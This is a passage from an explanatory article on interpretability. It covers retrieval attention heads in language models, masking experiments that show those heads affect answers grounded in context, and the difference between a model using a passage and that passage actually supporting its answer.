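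They also reduced the influence of the top five heads and feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) in Qwen2-7B. The rate of answers that contradicted correct information in the text fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, while the F1 score for factual accuracy barely changed. Doing the same to random components lowered the rate only to 12.7% and reduced F1 by almost 7 points. The intervention covered both heads and feed-forward layers, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from attention. The paper reports using 200 examples, but none of these rates corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 200.

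### Heads that copy from the text

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide clearer evidence that particular heads affect whether a model uses the text it is given. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. When the model writes a token from the hidden sentence in its answer, a head may attend most to that same token in the text. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens for which this happens, so a score of 0.9 on a ten-token sentence means that it happened for nine tokens.

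Retrieval heads, unlike the repetition heads in GPT-2, attend to a word in the text before the model writes that word, so their attention can help cause the answer.

Only about 3% to 6% of heads had a retrieval score above 0.1, and 45% to 73% had a score of zero. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, reduced every tested model's result on this retrieval test to below 50. Masking other heads at random had a much smaller effect. Without the retrieval heads, the models still wrote fluent sentences but invented the answer.

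Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on questions about recent news articles, which the models couldn't answer from memory. F1 fell by 9.2% in one test and 23.1% in another, while masking random heads made no significant difference. When Mistral-7B gave only a final answer to general-knowledge and mathematics questions, masking retrieval heads barely affected its performance. Masking did affect performance when the model wrote out its reasoning first, since it then had to refer back to the question and its earlier steps.

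When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token (the attention sink), so attention to that token was a useful sign in this test that the model had failed to retrieve the sentence. But the retrieval score counts only exact copying, so a head that helps a model paraphrase could score zero. Li and colleagues tried to cover paraphrases by measuring changes in each head's output instead.

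A follow-up, *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), used retrieval heads in training. Its method, RetMask, generates one response with the heads active and another with them masked, then trains the model to prefer the first. The paper reports better performance on long texts. This is further evidence that the heads are useful, although the training changes the whole model rather than only those heads.

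### Used but not supporting

Attention is good evidence that a model used a passage if a head attends to the relevant words before the model writes the answer, and masking that head changes the answer more than masking comparable heads does. Removing the passage should also change the answer. A small effect from masking one head is harder to interpret, because other heads may supply the same information or earlier layers may already have moved it to other tokens.

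Even a clear effect doesn't show that the passage supports the answer. Suppose a passage says only that a tunnel opened in 1923, and the model confuses the tunnel with the bridge and says that the bridge opened in 1923. If removing the sentence lowers the probability of "1923" from 0.9 to 0.2, the JSD is 0.275, exactly as in the example where the sentence gave the right year. Use and support can occur in any combination:

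| | Removing the sentence changes the answer | Removing the sentence doesn't change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The sentence supports the answer** | The model reads the bridge's year in the sentence. | The model already knows the year, or another sentence repeats it. |
| **The sentence doesn't support the answer** | The model gives the tunnel's year for the bridge. | The sentence is about something else, and the model ignores it. |

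Wu and colleagues observed errors like the confusion between the bridge and the tunnel without masking any heads. The retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text, and the model copied irrelevant content from it. Masking those heads might well have changed the answer. That would have confirmed that the model was using the text, but not that the text supported the answer.
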